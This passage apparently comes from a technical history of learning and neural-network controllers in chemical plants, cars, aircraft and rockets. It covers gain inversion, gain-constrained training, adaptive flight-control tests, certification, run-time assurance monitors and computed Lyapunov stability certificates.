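A predictive controller uses a model of the plant to calculate a series of future inputs that would bring the outputs to their targets within the plant's limits. It applies the first input, measures the result and calculates again, typically about once a minute. It usually sends target values to simpler controllers, which adjust the valves every second or so. These are mostly PID controllers, which respond to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

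In 1999, vendors told Qin and Badgwell that they had installed 4,542 predictive controllers with linear models and 93 with nonlinear ones (*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, 2003). Of the 93, 49 used neural networks, 43 from Pavilion Technologies and 6 from Aspen Technology. Neural networks were therefore in about 1% of the reported controllers. This figure is rough because each vendor decided what to count as one application and the survey left out systems that companies had built for themselves.

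Refineries had 1,985 of the linear controllers and 13 of the nonlinear ones, whereas polymer plants had 17 linear and 21 nonlinear. A linear model is good enough for a process that stays near one operating point, but a polymer reactor has to switch between grades of plastic, and the effect of an input can change tenfold from one grade to another.

*Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, by Piche, Keeler and colleagues, describes the method Pavilion's engineers used. Their customers had years of records covering every grade, but would usually allow experiments at only one operating point. The engineers therefore split the model in two. A neural network trained on the records predicted where the outputs would settle for given inputs, and a simple linear equation described how they got there. For each change of grade, the controller took the network's slope at the old and new operating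 points and interpolated between them.

Their main example is a Chevron polyethylene reactor in Texas with seven inputs and five outputs. Piché and colleagues report that the controller halved both the variance of the main quality measure and the average time for a grade change, and ended unscheduled shutdowns. These are a vendor's claims, and the comparison is with the reactor's own past performance rather than with a good linear predictive controller on the same reactor, so they don't show how much the network contributed. *Nonlinear model predictive control using neural networks* (Piché, Sayyar-Rodsari and colleagues, 2000), a later paper by Pavilion's engineers, adds power stations to the list of users.

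Steelmakers gave networks a similar supporting role. Siemens used them in rolling mills to correct a physical model's prediction of the rolling force, which the mill used to set its rollers before each strip arrived. Some of these networks kept learning from finished strips, but conventional control loops controlled the thickness while a strip was running. In the United States, Neural Applications Corporation sold a network that helped position the electrodes in electric arc furnaces. The reported savings again came largely from the vendor.

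### Gain inversion

Process engineers use "gain" for the slope of a plant's settled output against its input. A model can predict the output well and still have a gain of the wrong sign. Suppose that opening a valve by one percentage point raises the melt index of a plastic, a measure of how easily it flows, by 0.02. The records contain three slightly inaccurate measurements:

| Valve opening | True melt index | Recorded melt index |
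|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 50% | 10.20 | 10.35 |
| 60% | 10.40 | 10.30 |

A network that joins the recorded points with straight lines is never wrong by more than 1.5%. But between 50% and 60% its gain is −0.005, while the true gain is +0.02. If the valve is at 55%, the melt index is 10.30 and the target is 10.35, a controller that relies on the network's local gain closes the valve by ten points. The melt index then drops to 10.10, so the error grows from 0.05 to 0.25.

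Feedback doesn't correct this. Most predictive controllers compare the latest measurement with the model's prediction and add the difference to later predictions. That moves the model's curve up or down but leaves its slope unchanged.

More cautious moves don't help either. Let p be the plant's gain and m the model's, and suppose the controller makes only a fraction κ of the move it calculates, then waits for the plant to settle. Each move multiplies the error by

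1 − κp/m.

If p and m have the same sign, a small enough κ puts this factor between 0 and 1, and the error dies out. If they have opposite signs, the factor is above 1 for every κ, and the error grows. In the example it is 5 for full moves and 1.4 for moves a tenth as large. The stability theorems of 1980 required the designer to know the sign of the plant's gain. Process engineers usually know it from the chemistry, but a network trained on records can have a gain of the opposite sign.

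Gain inversion can also happen with perfect measurements. Suppose a tank's temperature rises by 2 degrees for each unit of steam and falls by 3 for each unit of cold feed, and the operators always add one unit of steam per unit of feed. In the records, the temperature then falls by 1 degree for each extra unit of steam. A model that predicts temperature from steam alone fits perfectly with a gain of −1, although the true gain is +2. Including the feed as an input doesn't fix this. Any two gains that add up to −1 fit equally well, because the records lack the excitation needed to separate them.

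This was a real risk for Pavilion's method. Piche and colleagues mention that other engineers had ignored historical records partly because feedback controllers were running when the data were collected. Piche and colleagues used two years of such records for the Chevron reactor, along with knowledge of the process, and ran no experiments. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the general warning that being able to predict a system does not mean being able to control it to the early years of adaptive control.

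A model gain close to zero causes a different problem, because a controller in effect divides by the gain to calculate the size of a move. The gain can become this small far from the training data, where S-shaped neurons flatten out. The slope of tanh x is 1 at x = 0 but only 0.00018 at x = 5, which would make the calculated move about 5,500 times as large.

### Limits on the slope

One remedy is to put the engineer's knowledge into the training. Eric Hartman of Pavilion developed a method for this, published in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints* (2000). The engineer sets limits on each gain, and training penalises the network for violating them as well as for fitting the data poorly.

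In the melt index example, suppose the engineer requires a gain of at least 0.01. The best fit then passes through 10.275 at 50% and 10.375 at 60%. It misses both recorded values by 0.075, but it is closer to the true values than the unconstrained network was. The true gain is still twice the model's, so full moves would make the error alternate between 0.05 and −0.05 indefinitely. Smaller moves can fix this because the model's gain now has the right sign, and moves half as large reach the target in one step.

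A penalty acts only at the points where the training procedure checks the slope. Paul Turner and John Guiver, engineers at Aspen Technology, made this objection in Turner and Guiver, in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, which lists ten reasons never to use neural networks in plant control. Their alternative replaces the S-shaped neuron with its integral. For example, the function

y = log cosh x + 1.1x

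has the slope tanh x + 1.1, which lies between 0.1 and 2.1 for every x, including values far outside the data. In a network of such functions, the weights give limits on every gain, and training can hold those limits to values the engineer chooses. Far from the data, the model becomes a straight line.

The mathematics is sound, but the paper also promotes a new Aspen product, for which it claims more than 30 uses in polymer production. It says that engineers had to suppress or bypass every neural network they installed in a plant. Aspen's earlier product, on which Guiver had worked, was designed to do this. According to Qin and Badgwell, it calculated a confidence index and gradually switched from the network to a linear model when the index was low. That is a sensible fallback, much like Sanner and Slotine's sliding controller, and the need for one is a weak argument against the network.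 Martin's *Designing Neural Network Gain Models That Extrapolate for NMPC* describes Pavilion's solution as a physical model that a neural network modifies.

Turner and Guiver became more careful about extrapolation. In their first paper they called it "robust, elegant and intelligent", but in the abstract of the 2005 journal version, *Introducing the bounded derivative network*, they conceded that extrapolating is typically no advantage unless the engineer understands the process completely.

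With several inputs and outputs, the right sign for every gain is not enough. Suppose two valves affect two outputs:

y₁ = u₁ + 0.9u₂, y₂ = 0.9u₁ + u₂.

The model has 1.1 where the plant has 0.9, so all four of its gains are positive and close to the true values. According to the model, closing the first valve by one unit and opening the second by one would raise y₁ by 0.1 and lower y₂ by 0.1. On the real plant, the same changes lower y₁ by 0.1 and raise y₂ by 0.1. Limits of 0.8 to 1.2 on each gain would allow both the plant and this model, so a designer also has to check combinations of gains.

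Even so, limits on gains suited the market better than stability theorems did. An engineer who knows the process can state the sign and rough size of a gain, but the theorem of Lewis and colleagues needed a bound on the ideal weights of a network, which nobody in a plant could supply. Piche and colleagues also report that users accepted the method more readily because they could choose how much nonlinearity to allow. If the upper and lower limits are equal, the controller is effectively linear, and users can widen the limits as their confidence grows.

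A limited guarantee was enough for these plants because most were stable and slow, and operators could step in. For such a plant with one input and one output, the factor 1 − κp/m shows that the right sign and enough caution bring the error to zero. Qin and Badgwell found that practitioners did not see closed-loop stability as a serious problem. Practitioners wanted to know which variables to use, when a model was good enough to stop testing, and when a nonlinear controller was worth its extra cost.

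The idea of training models under constraints that express knowledge of the process has lasted. Rockwell Automation sought a patent on it in *Empirical Modeling with Globally Enforced General Constraints* (Sayyar-Rodsari, Hartman and Schweiger, 2020).

### Ford's frozen networks that adapt

A controller with a frozen formula can still adapt if it has a memory, because the stored value can change. Suppose the plant is y(t+1) = y(t) + bu(t), where b is an unknown constant, either 1 or −1. The controller stores a sign s, which starts at +1, and applies u = −sy. If y moves in the opposite direction from the one s implies, the controller reverses s. If b = −1 and y starts at 1, the first input takes y to 2. The controller then reverses s, and the second input takes y to zero.

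Werbos proposed in 1990 that training could produce such formulas automatically, and called this "learning offline to be adaptive online". The controller is a recurrent network, so it has the memory that this requires. Lee Feldkamp and Gintaras Puskorius developed the approach at the car maker Ford. In their "multistream" training, the network controls many plants, or many runs of one plant, in parallel, and each change to the weights accounts for all of them. This stops the network from forgetting one plant while it learns another. The network can reduce its total error only by identifying the plant from recent measurements. Engineers freeze the weights after training.

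Adaptation of this kind is reliable only for the plants it was trained on. The controller with the remembered sign works perfectly for b = 1 and recovers in two steps for b = −1. With b = 3, it takes y from 1 to −2, then 4, then −8, doubling the error at each step. It never reverses s, because y moves in the expected direction. Tests on the training plants would not reveal that the controller had learned to detect the sign of b but not its size.

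Werbos distinguishes drift in familiar quantities, such as friction or mass, from changes that nobody foresaw. Offline training can prepare a network for such drift, but Werbos argues that only learning during operation can deal with unforeseen changes.

Freezing the weights stops them from drifting or bursting, and it means every car gets the controller that the engineers tested. The engineers can then analyse stability for a fixed nonlinear system, the kind that Suykens and colleagues studied, although such a system can still be unstable. Werbos reports that Michael Athans, a robust control theorist, found that aerospace controllers are easier to get approved if they are frozen before flight.

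In 1998 Werbos, who had proposed the underlying idea, called Ford's work the most impressive success of neural networks in real-world control. Puskorius, Feldkamp and Leighton Davis had reported tests of idle speed control on a real vehicle in 1996. But the network that Ford publicised in a production car, the Aston Martin DB9 of the mid-2000s, detected engine misfires. Because it was a diagnostic tool, its errors could not feed back into the engine as a controller's errors could.

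### The relay auto-tuner

The adaptive products that sold well were much simpler. In 1984 Karl Johan Åström and Tore Hägglund introduced a way to tune a PID controller at the push of a button. For a short time, a relay takes over from the controller. It sets the input to +d when the output is below its target and to −d when it is above. Most plants then oscillate at about the frequency where they delay a signal by half a cycle, which is where too high a gain makes the loop unstable. If the output oscillates with amplitude a, the highest stable gain is approximately

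4d/(πa).

In this experiment, with d = 1, the output of Rohrs's plant oscillates with a period of 0.39 seconds and an amplitude of about 0.075. The formula then gives a gain limit of 17, which the gain in Rohrs's simulations drifted past. The tuner needs no model of the fast dynamics that the adaptive controllers had ignored, because the experiment measures their effect directly. A traditional rule for a proportional controller sets the gain to half the limit, about 8.5.

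The relay also provides its own excitation at the frequency that matters most for stability. After a few cycles the experiment ends and the gains stay fixed, so the parameters have no time to drift. However, the controller doesn't adjust to later changes in the plant until someone tunes it again.

Qin and Badgwell described self-tuning and on-demand tuning PID controllers as very successful in the marketplace, but only two adaptive predictive controllers had reached the market, despite strong demand. They attributed this to the difficulty of adaptive control in the real world and expected no change without a theoretical breakthrough. Two decades later, PID loops still dominated process control, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019). It notes that these loops generally need no process model and that all the major vendors supply software to tune them.

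### Why so few learning controllers

Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry engagement with control research*, report a 2018 survey of an industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control. Of its 77 members, 66 answered. The table gives the share who thought that a method had a high impact in practice, or would have one in the coming years:

| Method | High impact in 2018 | High impact expected |
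|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% |
| Predictive control | 62% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 42% |
| Intelligent control | 24% | 59% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 44% |

"Intelligent control" usually means neural networks and fuzzy logic. An earlier survey that Samad published in 2017 gave similar results. Among members with an aerospace background, 29% rated the impact of adaptive control as high, as did 30% of those from the car industry and 9% of those from the process industries.

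These ratings are opinions, some of them poorly informed. Only 59% of the process industry members gave predictive control a high rating, although their industry had thousands of installations. Samad and colleagues conclude that the respondents were unaware of many applications, and add that companies often do not publicize successful ones. The survey is fair evidence that learning controllers had a poor reputation, but weaker evidence of how many were in use.

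The lack of stability guarantees is a poor explanation for chemical plants' distrust of neural networks, because linear predictive controllers spread to thousands of sites without such guarantees. Qin and Badgwell found that no commercial product made full use of the theory that guarantees stability when the model is perfect, and that only one vendor used estimates of model error in the design. The other vendors relied on simulation. Plant engineers accepted controllers without a stability proof when they could test them, watch them and switch them off. They distrusted neural networks because one might move a valve the wrong way.

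Maintenance mattered too. Turner and Guiver, who were selling a competing product, complained that neural models were excessively expensive because they needed constant retraining as the process changed. Linear models also needed work, since the plant test for one could take 5 to 15 days of round-the-clock supervision. But Qin and Badgwell, one of whom also worked for Aspen by the time they published, agree that a nonlinear model built from data needs even more testing, and that no systematic method existed for building one.

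The main reason process plants rarely adopted neural networks is that they offered little benefit over linear models. Much of the money in predictive control comes from running a plant closer to its limits, such as a maximum temperature, and a linear model is usually enough for that. This explanation also fits the pattern of adoption. Nonlinear controllers outnumbered linear ones only in polymer plants and in air and gas processing, and a single linear model works worst in polymer reactors. If distrust had been the main obstacle, neural networks should have been about equally rare in every type of plant.

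Controllers are harder to adjust in cars than in factories. Samad and colleagues point out that a chemical reactor may produce tens of millions of dollars' worth of goods a year, which easily pays for an on-site engineer to adjust its controller. A car maker puts one controller design into tens or hundreds of thousands of vehicles, and changing it means a recall. The car maker therefore has to resolve problems before the first sale that a process engineer could resolve by watching the reactor run. If the controller keeps learning after the sale, it is also no longer the controller that the car maker tested.

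## 1996 to 2026: learning controllers in aircraft and rockets, and their certification

Aircraft designers had a stronger reason than car makers to want a controller that learns in use. A jammed tail surface suddenly changes how an aircraft behaves, and a controller tuned for an aircraft without the fault may no longer fly it well. Engineers can prepare for some failures, but not for every combination of them.

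The US Air Force Research Laboratory paid Boeing to try a learning controller on the X-36, a tailless, remotely piloted fighter at 28% scale that was unstable in pitch and yaw. According to NASA's *X-36 Tailless Fighter Agility Research Aircraft*, the X-36 made two flights in December 1998 with an adaptive neural network running alongside the original control laws. The engineers simulated several control-surface failures, and each time the network compensated well enough for the aircraft to fly safely. But NASA doesn't report how well the original laws alone handled the same failures, so it's hard to tell how much the network contributed.

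### A frozen network trained for the wrong nozzles

NASA's programme, the Intelligent Flight Control System, used an F-15 fighter modified with canards, extra control surfaces ahead of the wing. The first network did not learn in flight. Williams explains in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the network replaced large tables of aerodynamic coefficients, such as how strongly a given tail deflection pitches the nose. A conventional controller continuously recalculated its gains from these coefficients.

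The aircraft made 15 flights with this system in the spring of 1999. NASA told FlightGlobal that the system worked extremely well overall but overshot a little in pitch, and that some pilots found it "a bit sloppy". After the flights, the team discovered that they had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, while the aircraft had round ones, so the controller was using coefficients for a different aircraft.

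When the project restarted in 2001, the engineers left the error in place to see whether a learning system would find it. They added an algorithm that estimated the coefficients in flight and a second network that stored the corrections. In the 2003 flights, the computer recorded these corrections but did not pass them to the controller.

The algorithm originally estimated 26 coefficients. Pilots tend to move several control surfaces together, which makes the effects of each surface hard to separate, so the engineers cut the number to 13. They also used a 15-second automatic manoeuvre that moved the surfaces at different frequencies, which supplied the persistent excitation that ordinary flying lacked. Two such manoeuvres gave almost the same value for the largest correction, which changed one pitch coefficient by more than half. For two smaller corrections, the two estimates differed by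 roughly a factor of two. In simulation, the corrections improved the predicted handling from the second of three standard levels to the first.

### Learning in flight on the F-15

In 2006 the team let a different set of networks help control the aircraft. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the design. A conventional controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate the control surface positions for each manoeuvre, and three networks added corrections in roll, pitch and yaw.

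Each of these networks was just a weighted sum of a few signals, such as the tracking error and its integral, and the one for pitch had seven weights. The learning rule used in flight combined three of the 1980s repairs: the e-modification leak of Narendra and Annaswamy, a dead zone and a fixed limit on each weight.

In one set of tests, the engineers froze the left half of the horizontal tail, which controls both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick back then also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how well they could hold their position. On the Cooper-Harper scale they used, 1 is best, and 7 or more means that the pilot cannot do the task adequately:

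| Left tail surface frozen at | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its normal position | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot B's two ratings of 7 came from oscillations in roll that the pilot's own corrections sustained. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, traced the oscillations mainly to one weight, which fed roll motion into the pitch command. This weight reduced the unwanted pitching but spoiled the roll response. Increasing another weight, in the roll network, would have corrected the problem, but the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillations, so that weight did not change. The engineers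 had set the dead zone at 120% of the errors they saw in fairly aggressive simulated flying. A narrower dead zone would have allowed the weight to adjust but made the networks more sensitive to small errors.

The pilots were also learning. Pilot A rated the first frozen surface 5 without the network, then 3 on a later flight with the same failure. During the formation task, the pilot unconsciously began to move the stick diagonally, which cancelled much of the roll. This left the network less to improve and made pitch and roll motions occur together in the data the network learned from.

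Bomben and colleagues concluded that the conventional controller was already so robust that the network's full contribution was hard to determine. They also had to do a great deal of tuning, which they said "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". For example, the networks could reduce the coupling between pitch and roll only after the designers added explicit connections between the two. Werbos had argued that only learning during operation can deal with unforeseen changes, but on the F-15 such learning could deal only with changes for which the designers had provided a suitable weight.

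### Better tracking and a shrinking margin

The network did more good when the engineers made the aircraft less stable. The canards normally move with the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. By reversing and strengthening this response, the engineers could bring the aircraft close to instability. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured how far the gain of the pitch loop could then fall before the loop became unstable:

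| Canard response, as a multiple of normal | Safe reduction in gain, network off | Safe reduction in gain, network on |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.1-fold |
| −1.0 | 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold |
| −1.25 | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| −1.5 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| −1.75 | 1.07-fold | not flown |

This is the best evidence from the programme that learning can make a damaged aircraft safer. But the weights did not settle. At the end of each test sequence, the pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster until the aircraft could no longer keep up. No controller could have removed the resulting error, but the learning rule responded to it by raising the gain. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre, the gain rose again. The aircraft then followed its reference model more closely, but a smaller further increase in gain would now make the loop unstable. Bosworth warned that continued learning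 could eventually make the aircraft's structure vibrate.

The scalar loop with the hidden lags behaved the same way. Its error shrank for 32 hours while the loop approached instability. The F-15's learning rule had no measure of the stability margin, so it could react to a shrinking margin only after oscillations had begun.

### Fewer weights on the F/A-18

In 2011 NASA tested simpler adaptive controllers on an F/A-18 fighter, partly because simple controllers should be easier to verify. *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, compares three of them, each with two to four effective adaptive parameters. Each added pitch and roll corrections to a conventional controller.

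In one simulated failure, moving the stick sideways also pitched the aircraft. The two simpler controllers had no term for this coupling. They could only make the aircraft respond less strongly in pitch, and the next deliberate pitch command moved the parameter that controlled this back. The third controller had an extra term that could cancel the coupling. With this controller, all three pilots rated precise tracking of another aircraft as highly as they had without the failure.

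With the left tail surface frozen, the benefit was much less clear. One pilot gave all the controllers the same ratings for precise tracking. The other preferred the simplest adaptive controller to the conventional one, but rated the more elaborate versions no better than the conventional one. In the middle version, the designers divided the learning speed by a term that grew with the size of the signal, as in the remedy for the MIT rule. When the pilot's input passed through zero, learning suddenly sped up and the pitch parameter jumped about. The most complex controller avoided this and tracked much more accurately, but its rating was no better. Tracking error, the quantity that the learning rules reduced, was therefore a poor guide to how well the aircraft handled.

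### Why certification was difficult

The F-15 and F/A-18 systems remained experiments. Schaefer and colleagues reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not yet certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft. They cited a 2008 paper by Stephen Jacklin of NASA, *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*. Jacklin found no agreed certification process for such software, no adequate tools for analysing its stability and convergence, and no accepted measure of its performance outside normal conditions.

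Before an aircraft enters service, aviation authorities expect its manufacturer to show what its software will do. Developers write requirements, trace the code to them and test it. A learning controller can pass these steps in a narrow sense because its code, including the learning rule, never changes. But its weights change in flight, so testing it with one set of weights gives little evidence of how it will behave with the weights it has after an hour of turbulence.

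A Lyapunov proof covers all the weights the learning rule can reach, but only for plants that fit the assumed model. Controllers learn in flight to handle damage that the model may not include. A jammed surface can also push the remaining actuators to their limits, and the basic proofs do not account for those limits.

The usual stability margin doesn't fill this gap. For a fixed controller, the gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. In the scalar loop with dk/dt = x², the ideal proof holds however strong the actuator is, so it implies an unlimited margin. With the hidden lags included, freezing k gives a margin that shrinks by the hour. Each margin applies to the moment at which k is frozen, so none describes the controller as a whole. Bosworth also had to freeze the weights to calculate margins for the F-15, and he fixed them at their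 averages, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary.

Johann Schumann and Yan Liu worked on tools for checking the F-15's networks during operation. Their methods estimate how uncertain a network's output or weights are, given recent data. High uncertainty is a good reason to switch the network off, but the loop may be close to oscillating even when uncertainty is low, because low uncertainty shows only that the data fit a narrow range of weights.

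Certification only partly explains why these controllers stayed out of airliners. The flight tests gave manufacturers little reason to pay for certification, since conventional controllers and skilled pilots already handled many of the simulated failures, and the networks sometimes made matters worse. As in the process industries, the benefit over a good fixed controller was often small.

### Guided bombs

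Boeing put adaptive control into production on the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, starting with a 500-pound version. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Robust Adaptive Control for the Joint Direct Attack Munition* (2011) describes the design as a fixed robust controller with an adaptive one added to it. The adaptive part compensates for errors in the assumed aerodynamics and mass of the bomb.

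On a later laser-guided version, the adaptive part acts only if the bomb begins to deviate from its expected behaviour. Boeing could therefore add a laser sensor to the nose without expensive wind tunnel tests. This account comes from two Boeing engineers and gives no accuracy figures. One of them, Eugene Lavretsky, also co-wrote the simulations of the X-15 crash.

A bomb is an easier case than an airliner because it carries no crew, doesn't need a civil certificate, and flies so briefly that slow parameter drift has little time to do harm.

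### One adjustable gain on a Moon rocket

NASA accepted adaptive control for a rocket designed to carry astronauts, the Space Launch System (SLS), by allowing it to change very little. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, explain that a conventional controller steers the rocket with gains prepared for each part of the ascent. The adaptive part multiplies its command in each axis by a single number k, which is normally 1. Without its limits, and with one filter simplified, the rule is

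dk/dt = c[Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ − (k − 1)],

where c, Kₑ and Kₛ are positive constants. The signal yₑ grows when the rocket fails to follow its reference model, and this raises k. The signal yₛ grows when the steering command contains fast oscillations, and this lowers k. The designers took the second idea partly from the X-15's gain changer.

In 1995 a Conestoga rocket was lost because its designers had the wrong frequency for one of its bending motions. The controller and the bending structure kept each other oscillating, and the constant steering used up the limited supply of hydraulic fluid. A controller that lowered its gain might have prevented the loss.

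The last term in the rule is a leak, as in σ-modification, but it pulls the gain towards 1 instead of 0. In the scalar loop, the leak towards zero caused bursts. If the leak had pulled k towards 3 instead, the loop would have come to rest at k = 3 and x = 0 once the disturbance stopped. This repair requires the designer to already have a good fixed controller, as NASA did.

*Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) analysed a design in which the adaptive part multiplied the fixed controller's gain by a factor k, limited to between 0.5 and 2. Rocket engineers normally require a fixed controller to stay stable if its gain halves or doubles, so the adaptive part could use up this margin but not exceed it. If k reached 2 when the engines also responded more strongly than expected, the total gain could still be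 too high. The designers relied on k rising only when the rocket responded sluggishly.

Because k changes in flight, stability at every fixed value between 0.5 and 2 would not have been enough. NASA therefore also used the circle criterion, which is related to the sector test and covers gains that vary in any way within a range.

The Lyapunov proof covers only the terms of the algorithm that raise k and return it to 1, and NASA had to modify the design to make even this proof possible. The engineers knew of no such proof for the term that lowers k, so they analysed it with an approximation that treats oscillations as sine waves. They had deliberately departed from the standard Lyapunov designs where these did not suit the known ways rockets fail.

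Ordinary simulations did not help much either, because the fixed controller handled all the expected variations and k hardly moved. The engineers had to invent extreme cases to exercise the adaptive part. In simulation, the adaptive part added an average of 5 decibels to the gain margin, or a factor of about 1.8. In 2013 the engineers also flew the software through 95 trajectories on an F/A-18 that imitated the rocket's slow response. In some of these tests they deliberately made a structural vibration unstable, and the adaptive controller suppressed it.

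The SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. The adaptive part was active until the main engines shut down, and k mostly stayed within 10% of 1. It moved further in yaw as the boosters burned out, but stayed well within the range that simulations had predicted. In roll, k was more active than expected, probably because of friction in the engine mounts. The flight is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm on a normal ascent, but it couldn't show whether the adaptive part would save a malfunctioning rocket, because nothing went wrong that required it.

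### A monitor and a fallback

Limiting a single gain works only if the controller has a gain that engineers can interpret. With a large network, they can instead leave the weights unconstrained and limit the network's effect on the aircraft. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the plant, and a monitor switches to a simple, proved controller before the state reaches a point where the simple one could not recover. Sanner and Slotine's sliding controller had a similar role at the edge of their network's region.

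The plant dx/dt = x + u shows how an engineer can set the switching point. If the actuator can push with a force of at most 1, the fallback controller can bring the state back to zero only from points between −1 and 1. A monitor that checks the state every 0.1 seconds must switch to the fallback controller when the state is 0.81 or more from zero, because the learned controller could push outward at full force until the next check. If the monitor checked only every 0.7 seconds, it could not safely let the learned controller run at all.

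The proof still depends on the plant but no longer on the learned controller, which can be as complicated as the designer likes. If the actuator were 20% weaker than assumed, the fallback could recover only from points within 0.8 of zero, and a monitor set to 0.81 would switch too late.

The F-15 had a monitor of this general kind. Its networks ran on a single computer, whereas the main flight controls had four redundant channels. A "floating limiter" allowed small corrections however quickly they appeared, but large ones only if they built up slowly. If a correction stayed at the limit for too long or passed an outer boundary, the system switched off the experimental controller. Bomben and colleagues report that this worked well in normal flying, though the controller disengaged a few times during aggressive manoeuvres.

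However, switching off the experiment also removed the simulated failure, so the conventional controller always took over a healthy aircraft. After real damage, it would have to fly an aircraft it was not designed for. Even in the tests, the engineers avoided simulating larger failures because the sudden return to the normal aircraft would have been too violent.

In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a standard for this approach, which is called run-time assurance. The standard initially covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. It allows a designer to use a function too complex to certify by the usual methods if trusted monitors and recovery functions keep the aircraft within safe limits.

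### Current rules and learning in service

Regulators have begun to write rules for neural networks in civil aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance of March 2024 covers models whose training ends before approval and leaves learning during operation for later. In November 2025 the agency proposed a first set of formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, formed a joint group in 2019 to prepare a standard for developing and approving machine learning systems. The group limited the first version, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, to models trained offline. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety recommends an incremental approach. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and treats assurance of the two as different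 problems.

Under this approach, a manufacturer can still improve a network with data collected in service, but it has to retrain the network on the ground and get the new version approved. This prevents drift and bursting in flight, but not a mistake like the F-15's square nozzles, so the European guidance also asks developers to show that their training data are correct and represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

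## 2018 to 2026: neural controllers with computed certificates

The new aviation rules cover networks whose weights stay fixed in use. Such a network is an ordinary function, so a computer can try to prove that the control loop containing it is stable. Since about 2018, researchers have been training neural controllers together with a stability certificate, a function that anyone can check afterwards without knowing how the controller was trained.

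Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao started the current wave of research with *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). They trained a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together. A solver, a program that looks for a proof or a counterexample, searched for states that violated the Lyapunov conditions.

### Train, search, retrain, verify

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) describe a recent version of the method in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. One of their plants is a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Its state is an angle and a speed. The controller network has 177 parameters and the network for V has 342.

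The program first trains the controller to imitate a standard linear controller, which an engineer can calculate from the pendulum's equations. Starting from random weights often fails because a random controller can make the loop unstable, and then no V can fall along the loop's trajectories.

The program then keeps the controller fixed and trains V on sampled states. If the loop takes a state x to x′ in one step, the penalty is

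max(0, V(x′) − V(x) + δ),

which is zero only if V falls by at least the margin δ. Next, both networks train on this penalty together. Every ten rounds the program also searches for bad states. It starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that increases V(x′) − V(x) fastest, then adds any state where V rises to the training data.

After 500 rounds of training, the solver divides the region into rectangular cells and calculates an upper bound on V(x′) − V(x) in each. If every bound is negative, V decreases at every step that starts in the region. Otherwise, the states that failed the check are added to the training data and both networks are trained again.

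V must also be positive everywhere except at the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli guarantee this by writing V as ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where G is a network that always gives different outputs for different states. The solver then only has to check that V decreases.

A trajectory may leave the region even if the check succeeds, so not every state in the region is a safe start. The program therefore finds the lowest value c that V takes just outside the region, and certifies only the states inside where V is below c. A trajectory that starts at one of these states can't leave, because V would have to rise first.

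For the pendulum, the solver checked angles up to 12 radians and speeds up to 12 radians per second in either direction, a box with an area of 576. The certified starting states covered an average area of 132. The program then enlarged the box step by step, without retraining, until verification failed, and the certified area grew to 821. The procedure took about four minutes on a desktop processor. This pendulum is easy to control because its motor can exert about eight times the maximum torque from gravity.

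### How a solver covers every state

A solver can cover infinitely many states because it calculates with ranges. Take the plant dx/dt = x + u again, with this network of two neurons as the controller:

u = 1 − max(0, 2x + 1) + max(0, 2x − 1).

Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For small deviations x, the network applies a force u = −2x, and the force never exceeds 1 in magnitude. For positive x, V = x² decreases exactly when x + u is negative.

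Suppose the solver uses only the bounds a and b on x, both between 0 and 0.5. Then u is at most −2a, so x + u is at most b − 2a, and the range passes only if b is less than 2a. The range from 0.15 to 0.4 fails, although V falls everywhere in it, because the calculation allows x to be 0.4 while u is −0.3. If the solver splits the range at 0.25, both halves pass.

From 0.5 to 0.99, u is exactly −1 and a single range is enough. Below 0.5, the solver needs 19 ranges to reach a millionth, and no finite number of ranges reaches zero. Solvers of this kind therefore usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, so their proofs establish something resembling ultimate boundedness rather than convergence.

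Practical solvers use better bounds than this. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains a widely used solver, α,β-CROWN, which encloses a function between two linear functions instead of two constants. It splits the ranges that remain undecided and can process tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor.

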